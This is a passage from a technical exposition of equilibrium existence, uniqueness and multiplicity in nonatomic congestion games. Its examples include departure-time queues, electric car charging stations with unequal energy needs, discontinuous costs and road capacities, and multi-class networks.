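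Second, drivers may bunch together. Departure rates could grow without bound over ever shorter intervals, so that in the limit a positive mass of drivers leaves at the same instant. The first-come, first-served rule then no longer determines their order in the queue or, therefore, their travel times.

Such a mass departure can occur in equilibrium if early arrival has no cost. Suppose a single road lets the whole population through in one hour, and driving time outside the queue is negligible. Work starts at 9:00. Each hour of earlier departure costs 1, each hour of lateness costs 2, and arriving early costs nothing. In equilibrium, half of the population leaves at exactly 8:30, and the other half leaves at a steady rate from 8:30 to 9:30. The first half clears the queue by 9:00. The last driver leaves an hour later than the first half, which saves 1, but arrives half an hour late, which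 costs 1.

Bressan and Han exclude this by requiring ψ to be strictly increasing, so that a later arrival always costs something. Let φ′ₘₐₓ be the most that leaving a unit of time later can save, ψ′ₘᵢₙ the least that arriving a unit later can cost, and F the maximum flow on any road. Take two drivers of the same group on the same route, who leave at times t₁ < t₂ and arrive at s₁ < s₂. If n drivers of their group leave on this route between them, these drivers also arrive between them, so s₂ − s₁ is at least n/F. In equilibrium both drivers have the same cost, and therefore

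φ′ₘₐₓ(t₂ − t₁) ≥ ψ′ₘᵢₙ(s₂ − s₁) ≥ ψ′ₘᵢₙ n/F.

The average departure rate n/(t₂ − t₁) is thus at most

κ = φ′ₘₐₓF/ψ′ₘᵢₙ.

If ψ could be flat, ψ′ₘᵢₙ would be zero and there would be no bound. Suppose that, in the example, arriving an hour later adds 0.1 to the cost even before 9:00. The mass departure at 8:30 then becomes a rush that starts at 8:28, with about 53% of the population leaving in just over three minutes. The departure rate during the rush is ten populations an hour, which equals κ.

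The existence proof starts with departure rates that lie between 0 and 4κ on a bounded interval and are constant on each of finitely many short pieces of it. These rates form a finite-dimensional, compact and convex set, on which the variational inequality has a solution. Because the rates are bounded, a subsequence of the solutions converges weakly as the pieces get shorter. The cumulative number of departures then converges uniformly, and so do the arrival times, which makes costs continuous in the limit.

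It remains to check that the artificial limit of 4κ has not created a false equilibrium, a risk that also arises with Aashtiani and Magnanti's truncated map. If some drivers could move to a cheaper departure time, shifting a little traffic there would violate the variational inequality, unless the rate at that time were already 4κ. But while drivers depart at that rate, the queue grows so fast that leaving earlier is cheaper still. Bressan and Han therefore go back from this stretch to the nearest earlier piece where the rate is below the limit. Moving traffic there from the crowded time lowers the total cost, which again contradicts the inequality. The limit of the solutions is therefore an equilibrium of the original model, with no positive mass of drivers leaving at the same instant.

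## Electric cars that add unequally to congestion

Every car that queues for a road lengthens the queue by the same amount. At a charging station, a car that needs 40 kWh occupies a charging point four times as long as a car that needs 10 kWh, so the wait depends on which drivers come as well as on how many. If there were finitely many energy needs, we could treat each one as a class and use the Kakutani proof. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (Dupont, Petit and Séguret, 2026) lets the needs vary continuously across the population and proves that a pure equilibrium exists. The number of stations is finite, so the difficulties with infinitely many choices do not arise.

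### A cost that depends on who chose the station

Each driver corresponds to a point x in a bounded region X, which might record the driver's location and energy need. The distribution μ of drivers over X has a bounded density, so it is nonatomic. A profile a gives, for each station i, the share aᵢ(x) of the drivers at x who choose it. Their cost is

cᵢ(x) + hᵢ(aᵢ).

The personal part cᵢ(x) covers the price of the energy and the trip to the station. The congestion part hᵢ(aᵢ) is the same for everyone at station i, but it may depend on the whole function aᵢ, and therefore on who is there. In the charging application it depends on two totals,

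uᵢ = ∫ e(x)aᵢ(x) dμ(x) and vᵢ = ∫ e(x)²aᵢ(x) dμ(x),

where e(x) is the driver's energy need. The squares matter because a few very long charges hold up other cars more than many short ones with the same total energy.

### Why a potential usually fails to exist

Farokhi and colleagues showed that, with two types of vehicle, equal mutual influence is sufficient as well as necessary for a smooth potential. Dupont and colleagues extend this symmetry condition to a continuum of types. They also give a version that needs no derivatives, only costs that vary continuously as the population moves in a straight line from one profile to another. The total for each such move is the sum, along the line, of the costs of the stations drivers join minus the costs of those they leave. A potential exists if and only if these totals add up to zero around every triangle of profiles.

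Moving two groups of cars from station 2 to station 1 and back shows how unequal contributions violate this. Each group has mass 1, and large cars need 2 units of energy while small cars need 1. The congestion cost at station 1 is the total energy needed there. Station 2 has a constant cost, which is omitted from the changes below because it cancels over the round trip. A potential would have to rise by 1 as the large cars join station 1 and by 5/2 as the small cars follow, then fall by 2 as the large cars leave and by 1/2 as the small cars leave. It would end up 1 higher than it started, even though all the cars are back at station 2.

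In this case, if we count the large cars' costs double, the potential rises by 2 and 5/2 and falls by 4 and 1/2, so its net change over the trip is zero. Dupont and colleagues point out that such rescaling works whenever congestion depends on a single total to which every driver contributes. Multiplying each driver's costs by that driver's contribution leaves the driver's preferred station unchanged and produces a potential.

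The method generally fails when the congestion cost depends on two totals. An extra car with energy need e raises the cost by αe + βe², where α and β are the rates at which the cost grows with the two totals. Each driver's multiplier would have to be proportional to this amount, but in the charging formula the ratio of α to β changes with the traffic, so no fixed multiplier works.

Dupont and colleagues prove that there is no potential, before any such rescaling, if congestion increases smoothly with totals of this kind and no combination of the drivers' contributions is the same for everyone. The proof uses an exchange of drivers that changes the number of cars at a station but none of the totals. For example, three cars that need 20 kWh each can move from station 1 to station 2 in exchange for three that need 10 kWh each and one that needs 30. Both groups need 60 kWh in total and have a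 sum of squares of 1,200, so nobody's wait changes, but station 1 has one more car. If a small share of all drivers then moves from station 2 to station 1, the cost of station 1 rises relative to station 2, which affects the extra car. The second move therefore changes the cost of the first, but the first doesn't change the cost of the second, so symmetry fails.

Their written proof uses a different second move, which requires a group of drivers who add to one total and nothing to another. No such group exists when every car needs energy, but an equal share of all drivers works instead, so the result still holds.

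Other models of charging do have a potential. *Congestion Reduction in EV Charger Placement Using Traffic Equilibrium Models* (2025) constructs a convex potential and proves that each of its minimisers is an equilibrium. According to Dupont and colleagues, congestion in earlier models of station choice depends on the number of cars but not on their individual energy needs.

### Adding noise to the costs

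The existence proof starts with a smoother game. Each driver draws an independent random shock εᵢ for every station, and the cost of station i falls by σεᵢ, where σ > 0 sets the amount of noise. The shocks have the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value of at most z is exp(−e⁻ᶻ). This distribution gives the logit formula for the probability that a driver at x chooses station i:

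Fᵢ(a)(x) = exp(−(cᵢ(x) + hᵢ(aᵢ))/σ) / Σ exp(−(cⱼ(x) + hⱼ(aⱼ))/σ), summing over all stations j.

If the cost of one of two stations is 1 lower than the other's, a driver chooses the lower-cost station with probability 73% when σ = 1 and 99.995% when σ = 0.1. Other continuous shocks would also smooth the choices, but they would not give this simple formula.

An equilibrium of the noisy game is a profile with F(a) = a. Dupont and colleagues call the corresponding rule for individual choices a stochastic variational Nash equilibrium. Once drivers have seen their shocks, each almost surely has a single best station and chooses it. The probabilities describe only what an observer who cannot see the shocks would expect. They are the same as in a quantal response equilibrium, an established model of players who make random errors.

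The fixed point comes from the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to infinite dimensions:

*Let A be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a locally convex vector space, and let F be a continuous function from A to A. Then A contains a point a with F(a) = a.*

Here A is the set of profiles, which is compact under weak convergence. The congestion costs must be weakly continuous wherever they are finite. If profiles converge weakly, the N congestion costs then converge too, and so does every driver's logit probability. F is therefore continuous.

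Three further assumptions allow a saturated station to have an infinite wait. First, a station's congestion cost must grow without limit as the profile approaches one where that cost is infinite, so that the logit probability of choosing the station falls continuously to zero. Second, at least one station must have a finite cost under every profile, or the logit formula would divide zero by zero. Third, an empty station must have a finite cost. This rules out infinite waits at a fixed point, because nobody would choose a station with an infinite wait, so it would be empty and its cost would be finite.

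### Letting the noise vanish

Take a noisy equilibrium for each σ and let σ tend to zero. The congestion costs stay bounded. Since personal costs are bounded, drivers would abandon any station whose congestion cost grew without limit, and its cost would return to the finite cost of an empty station. By compactness, some sequence of the equilibria converges weakly to a profile a*, and its congestion costs converge to those of a*.

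A weak limit can be mixed even when every profile in the sequence is pure, as the alternating profiles showed. Dupont and colleagues rule out mixed limits by assuming that ties have measure zero, meaning that for any two stations i and j and any constant β, almost no driver has cᵢ(x) − cⱼ(x) = β. Almost every driver then has a single cheapest station at the limiting costs, and the probability that the driver chooses it tends to 1. The noisy profiles therefore converge to a* for almost every driver, not just weakly, and a* is a pure equilibrium because it assigns almost every driver the station that is cheapest under a*.

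The assumption on ties can fail in simple cases. Suppose two stations on a straight road charge the same price. For everyone who lives to the left of both, the difference in cost between the stations is the same: the cost of driving from one to the other. If prices differ, the difference also depends on the driver's energy need, and ties again have measure zero.

### Existence without noise

Schmeidler's first theorem already gives a mixed equilibrium when congestion costs are finite. Dupont and colleagues assume the weak continuity that the theorem requires, and its measurability condition holds because the personal costs are continuous. If ties have measure zero, almost every driver in this equilibrium makes a definite choice.

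Balder's 1997 theorem goes further by allowing payoffs of minus infinity, and hence infinite waits, and his examples include totals that weight players differently. With finitely many totals and a nonatomic population, his purification result also yields a pure equilibrium when ties have positive measure. Earlier work therefore implies that the charging game has an equilibrium.

Under the assumptions of Dupont and colleagues, Brouwer's theorem is enough to prove that a pure equilibrium exists. Drivers respond only to the list T of the N congestion costs. Because ties have measure zero, each T determines the choice of almost every driver, and these choices produce a new list of costs that depends continuously on T. If all congestion costs are at most K, this defines a continuous map from an N-dimensional box to itself, and any fixed point of the map is a pure equilibrium. If waits can be infinite,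 we can cap the costs at a large K. A station at the cap would attract nobody, so its cost would be that of an empty station, which is below K, and therefore the cap never binds at a fixed point.

### When the equilibrium is unique

Blanchet and Carlier (2014), in *Remarks on existence and uniqueness of Cournot-Nash equilibria in the non-potential case*, study players who have different personal costs but contribute equally to congestion. Their uniqueness theorem uses a strict form of the monotonicity condition for road costs, with numbers of players in place of flows. Unequal contributions can violate this condition. Suppose two cars that need 40 kWh each swap stations with three that need 10 kWh each. The station that receives the two cars then has fewer cars but a longer wait, while the other has more cars but a shorter wait, so the cost and the number of cars move in opposite directions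 at both stations.

Dupont and colleagues use a condition that compares totals instead of numbers of cars. It requires congestion at each station to depend on finitely many totals with nonnegative weights, and not to fall when any of these totals rises. Suppose two equilibria have different congestion costs. Label them so that some station's cost is lower in the first, and let p be a station whose cost is lower by the largest amount. Everyone who chose p in the second equilibrium also chooses it in the first, because no other station's cost is lower by more. Every total at p is then at least as large in the first equilibrium, so the cost at p cannot be lower there, a contradiction. The congestion costs are therefore unique, and since ties have measure zero, so is almost every driver's choice.

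The same argument works for the noisy game with any σ. Each driver has a cheapest station at the congestion costs of the noisy equilibrium. As σ tends to zero, the share of drivers for whom this station differs from their station in the pure equilibrium also tends to zero. Milchtaich had obtained a similar result for crowding games, in which the total weight of the players who choose each action is the same in every equilibrium.

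Uniqueness can fail if congestion lowers costs. In an example by Dupont and colleagues, drivers are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. Driver x has personal cost x at station 1 and 1 − x at station 2, and each station's congestion cost is minus the share of drivers who use it. Suppose everyone up to a cutoff s chooses station 1. The two stations then cost driver x

x − s and (1 − x) − (1 − s) = s − x.

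Station 1 has the lower cost for exactly the drivers below s, so every cutoff gives an equilibrium. This game has a potential because congestion depends only on the number of drivers, but the potential is zero at every cutoff, so it does not distinguish between these equilibria.

Adding noise selects one cutoff. If a share s of drivers uses station 1, the share choosing station 1 in the logit response increases with s, but always with a slope below 1. The two shares can therefore be equal at only one value of s, which by symmetry is 1/2. This is the noisy game's only equilibrium share for every σ > 0, so taking the noise to zero yields the cutoff 1/2 and none of the others.

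### The charging simulation

In the simulation by Dupont and colleagues, drivers' locations are uniform along a 10 km road and their energy needs are uniform between 0 and 50 kWh, independently of location. One station, at 3 km, charges €0.50 per kWh, and the other, at 7 km, charges €0.35. Each has two charging points of p = 150 kW. Driving costs €1.50 per km and waiting costs ω = €30 per hour. If λ cars arrive per hour, the waiting cost at station i is

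ωλ²uᵢvᵢ / (2p(4p² − λ²uᵢ²))

as long as the energy demand λuᵢ is below the station's capacity of 2p = 300 kW, and infinite otherwise. This is a standard approximation for a queue with two servers and random arrivals.

The computation solves for the two waiting costs rather than every driver's choice. It starts with both at zero and applies Broyden's method, which solves equations without computing derivatives, until the error is at most 10⁻¹². A cap of 100 keeps the costs finite during the search, and none of the reported solutions reaches it. With λ fixed at 10, as σ decreases, the probability of choosing the cheaper station approaches 0 or 1 for almost every driver, and a sharp boundary appears between the two groups.

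Dupont and colleagues then raise λ from 10 to 20 with σ = 0.005. They present the results as graphs, but the equilibrium without noise is easy to calculate from their parameters:

| Cars per hour | Share of cars at the cheaper station | Share of energy there | Waiting cost there | Waiting cost at the other station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 65% | €1.46 | €0.28 |
| 20 | 48% | 52% | €10.20 | €5.80 |

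Drivers who need more energy save more at the cheaper station, so they will travel farther to reach it. With 10 cars per hour, a driver between the stations who needs 10 kWh chooses the cheaper one from about 4.9 km onwards, and a driver who needs 40 kWh does so from about 3.4 km. As traffic grows, the longer wait at the cheaper station moves these switching points towards it. From about 18 cars per hour, the more expensive station has more cars, but the cheaper one still sells more energy. Dupont and colleagues emphasise this reversal, which would not appear in a model that counted only cars.

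With 10 cars per hour, total demand averages 250 kW, which either station could supply alone. All waiting costs are finite whatever drivers choose, so Schmeidler's theorem covers this case. At 12 or more cars per hour, a station that attracted every driver would have an infinite wait, and proving that an equilibrium exists requires Balder's theorem or the argument with the cap. Dupont and colleagues describe a sharp rise in waiting costs as λ approaches 2, which does not fit their range of 10 to 20 for λ. With the parameters they list, demand reaches the combined capacity of 600 kW at 24 cars per hour, and at that rate or above, no division of the drivers keeps both waits finite.

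## Costs that jump and roads with fixed capacities

The wait at a charging station grows continuously and without limit as the station nears capacity, but other costs jump. A full car park has no room for another car, and a toll may rise by a fixed amount once traffic passes a threshold. Proposals for such step tolls prompted Bernstein and Smith (1994) to study discontinuous costs in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs*. Wardrop's condition may have no solution with these costs, so several authors have changed the definition of equilibrium to restore existence.

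### A jump at half the traffic

Suppose drivers choose between two roads, and let x be the share on road 1. Road 1 costs 0 when x is at most 1/2 and 1 when x is larger, while road 2 always costs 1/2. No x satisfies Wardrop's condition, because drivers on road 2 want to switch when x is at most 1/2, and drivers on road 1 want to switch when x is larger. Mixed strategies do not help, because every driver strictly prefers one of the roads at every x.

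The best reply is 1 when x ≤ 1/2 and 0 when x > 1/2, so its graph is not closed and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

This example differs from the earlier one without an equilibrium only at x = 1/2, where road 1 now has the lower of its two costs instead of the higher. This makes road 1's cost lower semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point never exceeds the limit of its values along any sequence approaching that point. For a nondecreasing cost, this means taking the lower value at every jump.

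### Judging a move by the cost after it

At the even split, a driver on road 2 has cost 1/2 and could move alone to road 1 at cost 0, because one driver adds nothing to the traffic. But if a group of any positive size moved to road 1, more than half of the drivers would be there and each would have cost 1. Drivers on road 1 have cost 0 and no reason to move. So the even split is an equilibrium if we judge a move by the cost after a small group has made it. It is the only one, because if x is below 1/2, a small enough group can move to road 1 at cost 0, and if x is above 1/2, a group can leave road 1 and lower its cost from 1 to 1/2.

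Correa, Schulz and Stier Moses (2003), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, discuss this group test and identify it with Bernstein and Smith's definition of equilibrium, apart from the treatment of capacities. We can write it as a condition on every two routes r and s of the same class:

hᵣ > 0 implies cᵣ(h) ≤ lim cₛ(h + ε(eₛ − eᵣ)) as ε > 0 shrinks to zero,

where eᵣ stands for one unit of traffic on route r. (If the limit does not exist, take the lowest value that the costs approach.) When costs are continuous, the limit is cₛ(h) and the condition is Wardrop's.

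The group test also agrees with the case of finitely many drivers. With ten drivers, five on each road is a Nash equilibrium, because a sixth driver on road 1 would raise its cost to 1. With eleven, five drivers take road 1 and six take road 2. An equilibrium of this kind exists for any number of drivers, and the share on road 1 tends to 1/2 as the number grows. In this example, the equilibrium is lost in the continuum because a single driver no longer affects the cost. With finitely many drivers, one driver's effect at the jump is large, however small that driver's share of the traffic.

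Bernstein and Smith prove that equilibria in their sense exist under fairly general conditions when costs are lower semicontinuous. If each road has a nondecreasing cost that depends only on its own traffic, the potential Φ gives a short proof. Φ is still continuous, so it has a minimum at some flow h. Suppose a small group moves from route r to route s. Traffic stays the same on roads that belong to both routes. On the other roads of s, Φ rises at a rate equal to the cost just above the current traffic, which is the cost the group would face there. On the other roads of r, Φ falls at a rate equal to the cost just below the current traffic. By lower semicontinuity, this is the cost that drivers on r face. Since Φ cannot fall from its minimum, the group does not gain.

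The last comparison can fail without lower semicontinuity. In the earlier version of the example, Φ also has its minimum at the even split, but drivers on road 1 then have cost 1, and a group that moves to road 2 has cost 1/2. That version has no equilibrium even under the group test.

### Letting the cost take any value in the gap

At the even split, the cost is 0 on road 1 and 1/2 on road 2. Any single driver on road 2 could switch to road 1 without raising the cost there, so the split is an equilibrium only if drivers consider what would happen if others switched with them.

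de Palma and Nesterov (1998), in *Optimization formulations and static equilibrium in congested transportation networks*, propose a different concept, the normal equilibrium. It exists under very general assumptions and covers costs that are discontinuous or unbounded. Their examples include junctions with traffic lights, and for some of their cases the usual definitions cannot be used. Correa and Stier-Moses cite this work for the statement that Wardrop equilibria still exist if costs are only lower semicontinuous. That statement needs a modified definition of equilibrium. Under the ordinary Wardrop inequality it is false, as the jump example shows, since both of its road costs are lower semicontinuous and nondecreasing.

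A later model, in *Stationary Dynamic Solutions in Congested Transportation Networks* (Nesterov and de Palma, 2003), replaces a road's cost function with two numbers, a minimum travel time and a capacity. Below capacity, a journey takes the minimum time. At capacity, it may take the minimum time or any longer time, because a queue may have formed. In a steady state, traffic cannot exceed capacity.

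Suppose road A takes 10 minutes and road B takes 15, and each can carry 60 cars a minute. If 100 cars a minute set out, they all take road A at first, and a queue grows there until a journey on road A also takes 15 minutes. From then on, 60 cars a minute take road A and 40 take road B. The queue stays at 300 cars, a five-minute wait. With the same flows but no queue, the average journey would take 12 minutes instead of 15. If exactly 60 cars a minute set out, any time from 10 to 15 minutes on road A is consistent with equilibrium. If more than 120 cars a minute set out, there is no steady state.

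The same idea works for the jump example. Let the cost of road 1 at x = 1/2 be any number from 0 to 1. With the value 1/2, both roads cost the same and the even split satisfies Wardrop's condition. The original cost at the jump no longer matters, so lower semicontinuity is unnecessary:

| Definition of equilibrium | Road 1 costs 0 at x = 1/2 | Road 1 costs 1 at x = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wardrop's inequality | none | none |
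| Group test | x = 1/2, with costs 0 and 1/2 | none |
| Any cost in the gap | x = 1/2, with both costs 1/2 | x = 1/2, with both costs 1/2 |

Filling the gap where a cost jumps makes sense if something, such as a queue, can add the intermediate cost. It makes less sense for a toll that is either 0 or 1, since no driver ever pays 1/2.

### A capacity that rules out equilibrium

A hard capacity is an extreme kind of jump. Su and colleagues model travellers who value destinations differently, and use Schmeidler's theorem to obtain an equilibrium when capacities never bind. When capacities do bind, payoffs jump and the theorem no longer applies. Their small example shows that an equilibrium may not exist in this case.

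One unit of travellers can take a single road or stay at home. The road costs x when it carries x, and its capacity is 1/2. The travellers' values for the trip are spread evenly between 2 and 3. A traveller with value v receives v − x from the trip if the road is within capacity, and minus infinity if it is over capacity. Staying at home gives 0. There are three cases:

- If x is below 1/2, everyone at home would gain more than 3/2 by travelling.
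- If x is exactly 1/2, everyone at home would still gain at least 3/2. One more traveller has weight zero and does not push the road over capacity.
- If x is above 1/2, everyone on the road receives minus infinity and would rather stay at home.

There is therefore no equilibrium. Any large enough finite penalty has the same effect as the infinite one. Allowing mixed strategies does not create an equilibrium, since almost everyone strictly prefers travelling in the first two cases and staying at home in the third. The argument does not depend on differences in value, as it is the same if every traveller values the trip at 2.5. Su and colleagues also give a version in which everyone must travel, either on this road or on a second road with constant cost 1. At capacity, the first road costs 1/2, so every driver on the second road wants to switch to it.

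Under the group test, equilibria exist again. If half of the travellers are on the road, no group of positive size can join them without exceeding the capacity. This is an equilibrium whichever half is on the road, but the travellers' total value minus their travel costs can differ. The total is 1.125 if the travellers with values above 2.5 take the road, and 0.875 if those with values below 2.5 take it.

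Correa and colleagues use a still weaker definition for fixed demand. A route is saturated if any road on it is full, and a flow is an equilibrium if no class has an unsaturated route that costs less than a route it uses. A flow can meet this definition even when drivers could switch to a cheaper route. Suppose all traffic passes over a full road and then chooses between two uncongested roads with costs 1 and 2. If everyone takes the road with cost 2, the flow counts as an equilibrium because the cheaper route also contains the full road. This flow is not an equilibrium under the group test, because drivers who switch add no traffic to the full road.

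Even equilibria that pass the group test can be very inefficient. Correa and colleagues take Braess's network with its free link, give each of the two congestible roads a capacity of 1/2, and add a direct road from origin to destination with a large constant cost M. In one equilibrium, half of the drivers use both congestible roads and the free link, at a cost of 1. They fill both roads, so the other half must take the direct road, at a cost of M. In another equilibrium, the drivers divide evenly between the two original routes, and everyone has a cost of 3/2.

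A stricter definition allows only flows that minimise the potential among those that respect the capacities. This selects the second flow when M exceeds 2. A minimiser exists whenever some feasible flow respects the capacities, by the same compactness argument as without them. Correa and colleagues note that a minimiser also passes the group test. Su and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of the fixed-demand game is such a minimiser. The converse fails in their version with two roads, where the minimiser puts half of the drivers on each road but no Nash equilibrium exists.

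### Limits shared by all players

When players share a capacity, the actions open to one of them depend on what the others do. This description still works with finitely many players. Suppose ten drivers of weight 1/10 can use the road with capacity 1/2. If five are on it, the others must stay off. If four are on it, any one of the others may join. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to an action that is permitted given the others' choices.

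*Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a related definition to electric car charging. Each of finitely many players treats the average demand, and hence the price, as fixed, but still counts their own contribution towards the shared limit, so the limit restricts their choices.

With a continuum of players, each player's contribution to the total is zero. Jacquot and Wan point out that a player's permitted set then has no useful definition, because no single player can change whether the total is within the limit. If it is within the limit, every action is permitted to every player, and if it is beyond the limit, no player has a permitted action.

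Jacquot and Wan therefore apply the limit to the population as a whole. For route choice, a variational Wardrop equilibrium is a flow h that respects the limits and satisfies

Σ cᵣ(h)(h′ᵣ − hᵣ) ≥ 0 for every feasible flow h′ that also respects the limits.

This is the usual variational inequality on a smaller set. In the version with two roads, where the first costs x and has capacity 1/2 and the second costs 1, the condition becomes

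(x − 1)(x′ − x) ≥ 0 for every x′ from 0 to 1/2.

The first factor is negative, so x must be at least as large as every permitted x′. The only solution is x = 1/2.

With finitely many classes and routes, the earlier projection proof shows that an equilibrium exists if the limits define a closed and convex set and some feasible flow satisfies them. For a continuum of players, Jacquot and Wan prove existence by assuming that action sets and costs are convex and that the game is monotone, a condition that extends the one for road costs. They need neither monotonicity nor convex costs for an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium without shared limits.

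When travellers value the trip differently, the variational definition also determines who travels. If a traveller's value v counts as a negative cost, the trip costs x − v and staying at home costs 0. At x = 1/2, the total cost is lowest if the travellers with values above 2.5 take the road. Any other half of the population fails the condition, because exchanging some travellers for others who value the trip more would lower the total without exceeding the capacity. The group test does not include such exchanges.

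Jacquot and Wan acknowledge that an equilibrium under this definition need not be stable against deviations by a single player, since these do not affect the total. Here, a traveller with value 2.4 stays at home although the trip costs only 1/2. Jacquot and Wan defend the definition on the grounds that, in strongly monotone games, variational Wardrop equilibria are limits of equilibria with finitely many players, in which no player can gain by a permitted move.

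A charge for the road removes the weakness. If travellers pay 2 in addition to x, exactly those with values above 2 + x want to travel, and their share is 1 − x. This share equals the traffic x when x = 1/2, so traffic stays within capacity and nobody wants to deviate. Su and colleagues divide the charge into a toll of x = 1/2, for the delay each traveller imposes on others, and a capacity fee of 3/2. More generally, they prove that such tolls and fees can turn a social optimum into an equilibrium if travellers' payoffs are value minus cost and total delay on each road is a convex function of its traffic.

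According to Correa and Stier-Moses, modellers often interpret the price of a capacity limit as time spent queueing instead of a charge, but this approach is controversial. Traffic is the same under both interpretations, but welfare is lower with a queue. With a charge of 2, the travellers in the example keep a total gain of 1/8 and somebody collects revenue of 1. If each traveller instead faces a wait equivalent to a charge of 2, their total gain is still 1/8, but the revenue of 1 is lost.

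### Which jumps an ordinary equilibrium can tolerate

Carmona and Podczeck (2013), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with a Measure Space of Players*, keep the ordinary definition, in which a single player's move changes nothing, and replace continuity by a weaker condition. They call it continuous security. In its simplest form, and in terms of costs, it concerns every flow y that no equilibrium produces. There must be a neighbourhood U of y and a cost level α(i) for each player i such that:

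1. At every flow in U, almost every player has an action that costs at most α(i), and these actions can be chosen with a closed graph as the flow varies.
2. In every profile whose flow lies in U, a group of players of positive size pays more than α(i).

If costs depend on finitely many totals, this condition guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists for a population such as the interval. The condition extends one that McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky, and later Barelli and Meneghel, developed for games with finitely many players.

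In the jump example, the condition fails at x = 1/2. Every neighbourhood of 1/2 contains shares above 1/2, where the lowest available cost is 1/2, so α(i) must be at least 1/2 for almost every driver i. But at x = 1/2 itself, no driver's cost exceeds 1/2.

Carmona and Podczeck show that two earlier assumptions by Balder imply continuous security when the game meets their standard measurability and compactness conditions. The first is that each player's cost is lower semicontinuous in the action and the flow together. The second is that the lowest cost available to the player is upper semicontinuous in the flow, meaning it is never below the limit of its values at nearby flows. The jump example satisfies the first assumption but not the second, because the lowest cost is 0 at x = 1/2 and 1/2 when x is slightly larger. The earlier version, in which road 1 costs 1 at x = 1/2, satisfies only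 the second.

Some costs with jumps satisfy both conditions. Suppose road 1 costs x while at most half of the drivers use it and 1 above that, and road 2 still costs 1/2. The cost of road 1 jumps from 1/2 to 1, but the lowest available cost is continuous, since it rises with x until it reaches 1/2 and then stays there. An equilibrium therefore exists, and it is the even split. The step toll doesn't prevent an equilibrium here because road 2 already costs the same as road 1 when the toll rises.

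The theorem also allows a player's available actions to depend on the flow, so we can describe a capacity as a rule that removes the road from everyone's options once traffic exceeds 1/2. In the example of Su and colleagues, the best available payoff then drops from at least 3/2 to 0 just above capacity. This violates the theorem's assumption on the lowest cost, so the example's lack of an equilibrium does not contradict the theorem.

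Continuous security is weaker than the two assumptions together. Carmona and Podczeck illustrate this with a model in which an attack on a regime succeeds only if enough people join. We can restate it as a shuttle bus that runs only if at least a share θ of the population books. Booking costs c, between 0 and 1, and the ride is worth 1. The best available payoff jumps from 0 to 1 − c when bookings reach θ, which violates the second assumption. Yet there are two equilibria, one in which nobody books and one in which everybody does. The full form of continuous security covers this game because it lets us disregard the option of booking when we check the second property. The only remaining profile has no bookings, so its flow lies outside the neighbourhood, which consists of all shares strictly between 0 and 1.

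## Networks with more than one equilibrium

The shuttle bus has two equilibria because each booking makes the others worthwhile. Congestion has the opposite effect, since each driver on a road makes it less attractive to the others. If all drivers share the same cost functions, each road has the same cost in every equilibrium. But if classes of drivers have different cost functions, a congestion game can have several equilibria with different costs. An existence theorem then shows that there is at least one equilibrium, but not which one the drivers will reach.

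### Two strict equilibria on five roads

In 2005 Milchtaich gave an example with three classes. Roads 1 and 3 lead directly from the origin to the destination. Roads 2 and 4 lead from the origin to a junction, and road 5 leads from there to the destination. The table gives each class's cost on a road with total traffic x. A dash marks a prohibitive cost.

| Road | Class I (4/13 of drivers) | Class II (5/13 of drivers) | Class III (4/13 of drivers) |
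|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | 3.1 + x | – | – |
| Road 2 | 8x | x | – |
| Road 3 | – | 0.5 + x | 8x |
| Road 4 | – | – | 2.1 + x |
| Road 5 | x | x | x |

Each class therefore has two usable routes. Class I can take road 1 or route 2–5, class II can take route 2–5 or road 3, and class III can take road 3 or route 4–5.

In equilibrium A, class I takes road 1, class II takes route 2–5 and class III takes road 3. In equilibrium B, every class takes its other route. Road 5 then carries classes I and III together, with a flow of 8/13. To check that both are equilibria, we compare each class's cost with the cost of its alternative:

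| Equilibrium | Class | Cost of the route taken | Cost of the other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | I | 3.1 + 4/13 = 3.41 | 8 · 5/13 + 5/13 = 3.46 |
| A | II | 5/13 + 5/13 = 0.77 | 0.5 + 4/13 = 0.81 |
| A | III | 8 · 4/13 = 2.46 | 2.1 + 0 + 5/13 = 2.48 |
| B | I | 8 · 4/13 + 8/13 = 3.08 | 3.1 + 0 = 3.10 |
| B | II | 0.5 + 5/13 = 0.88 | 4/13 + 8/13 = 0.92 |
| B | III | 2.1 + 4/13 + 8/13 = 3.02 | 8 · 5/13 = 3.08 |

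Every driver would have a strictly higher cost on the other route, so both equilibria are strict. Class I is better off in B, and classes II and III are better off in A. The average cost is 2.10 in A and 2.22 in B.

The game has exactly one more equilibrium, in which all three classes are indifferent and each divides roughly in half between its routes. The costs there are 3.26, 0.84 and 2.76. Near this equilibrium, congestion can reinforce a choice. Suppose a small mass ε of class II moves from road 3 to route 2–5. Roads 2 and 5 each gain ε of traffic and road 3 loses ε, so the move by itself raises the cost of route 2–5 to class II by 3ε relative to road 3. But some of class I then leaves route 2–5 for road 1, and some of class III leaves route 4–5 for road 3. By the time these two classes are indifferent again, a mass of 9ε/11 has moved in each. Their moves lower the cost of route 2–5 to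 class II by 36ε/11 relative to road 3, which is more than the 3ε increase. More of class II therefore wants to follow, and the traffic moves towards A. A small initial move in the opposite direction sends it towards B.

### An equilibrium that is worse for everyone

On this network, no equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another, whatever the cost functions. Milchtaich derives this from the fact that every route contains a road that no other route uses. The network with two roads into a junction, two roads out of it and a direct road 5 lacks this property. In the earlier example, drivers on that network lost time by learning of a road.

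Here, class I has mass 3/7, and classes II and III have mass 2/7 each. Every class can take road 5. The alternative is route 2–3 for class I, route 2–4 for class II, and route 1–3 for class III. Road 5 has cost 6x for every class. For class I, the cost is 6/7 + 3x on road 2 and 3x on road 3. For class II, it is 8x on road 2 and x on road 4. For class III, it is x on road 1 and 8x on road 3.

If class I takes road 5 and the others go through the junction, everyone's cost is 18/7, or about 2.57. If class I goes through the junction and the others take road 5, everyone's cost is 24/7, or about 3.43. Both are equilibria, and so is every mixture of the two. Small changes to the numbers can make these two equilibria strict, with everyone still better off in the first.

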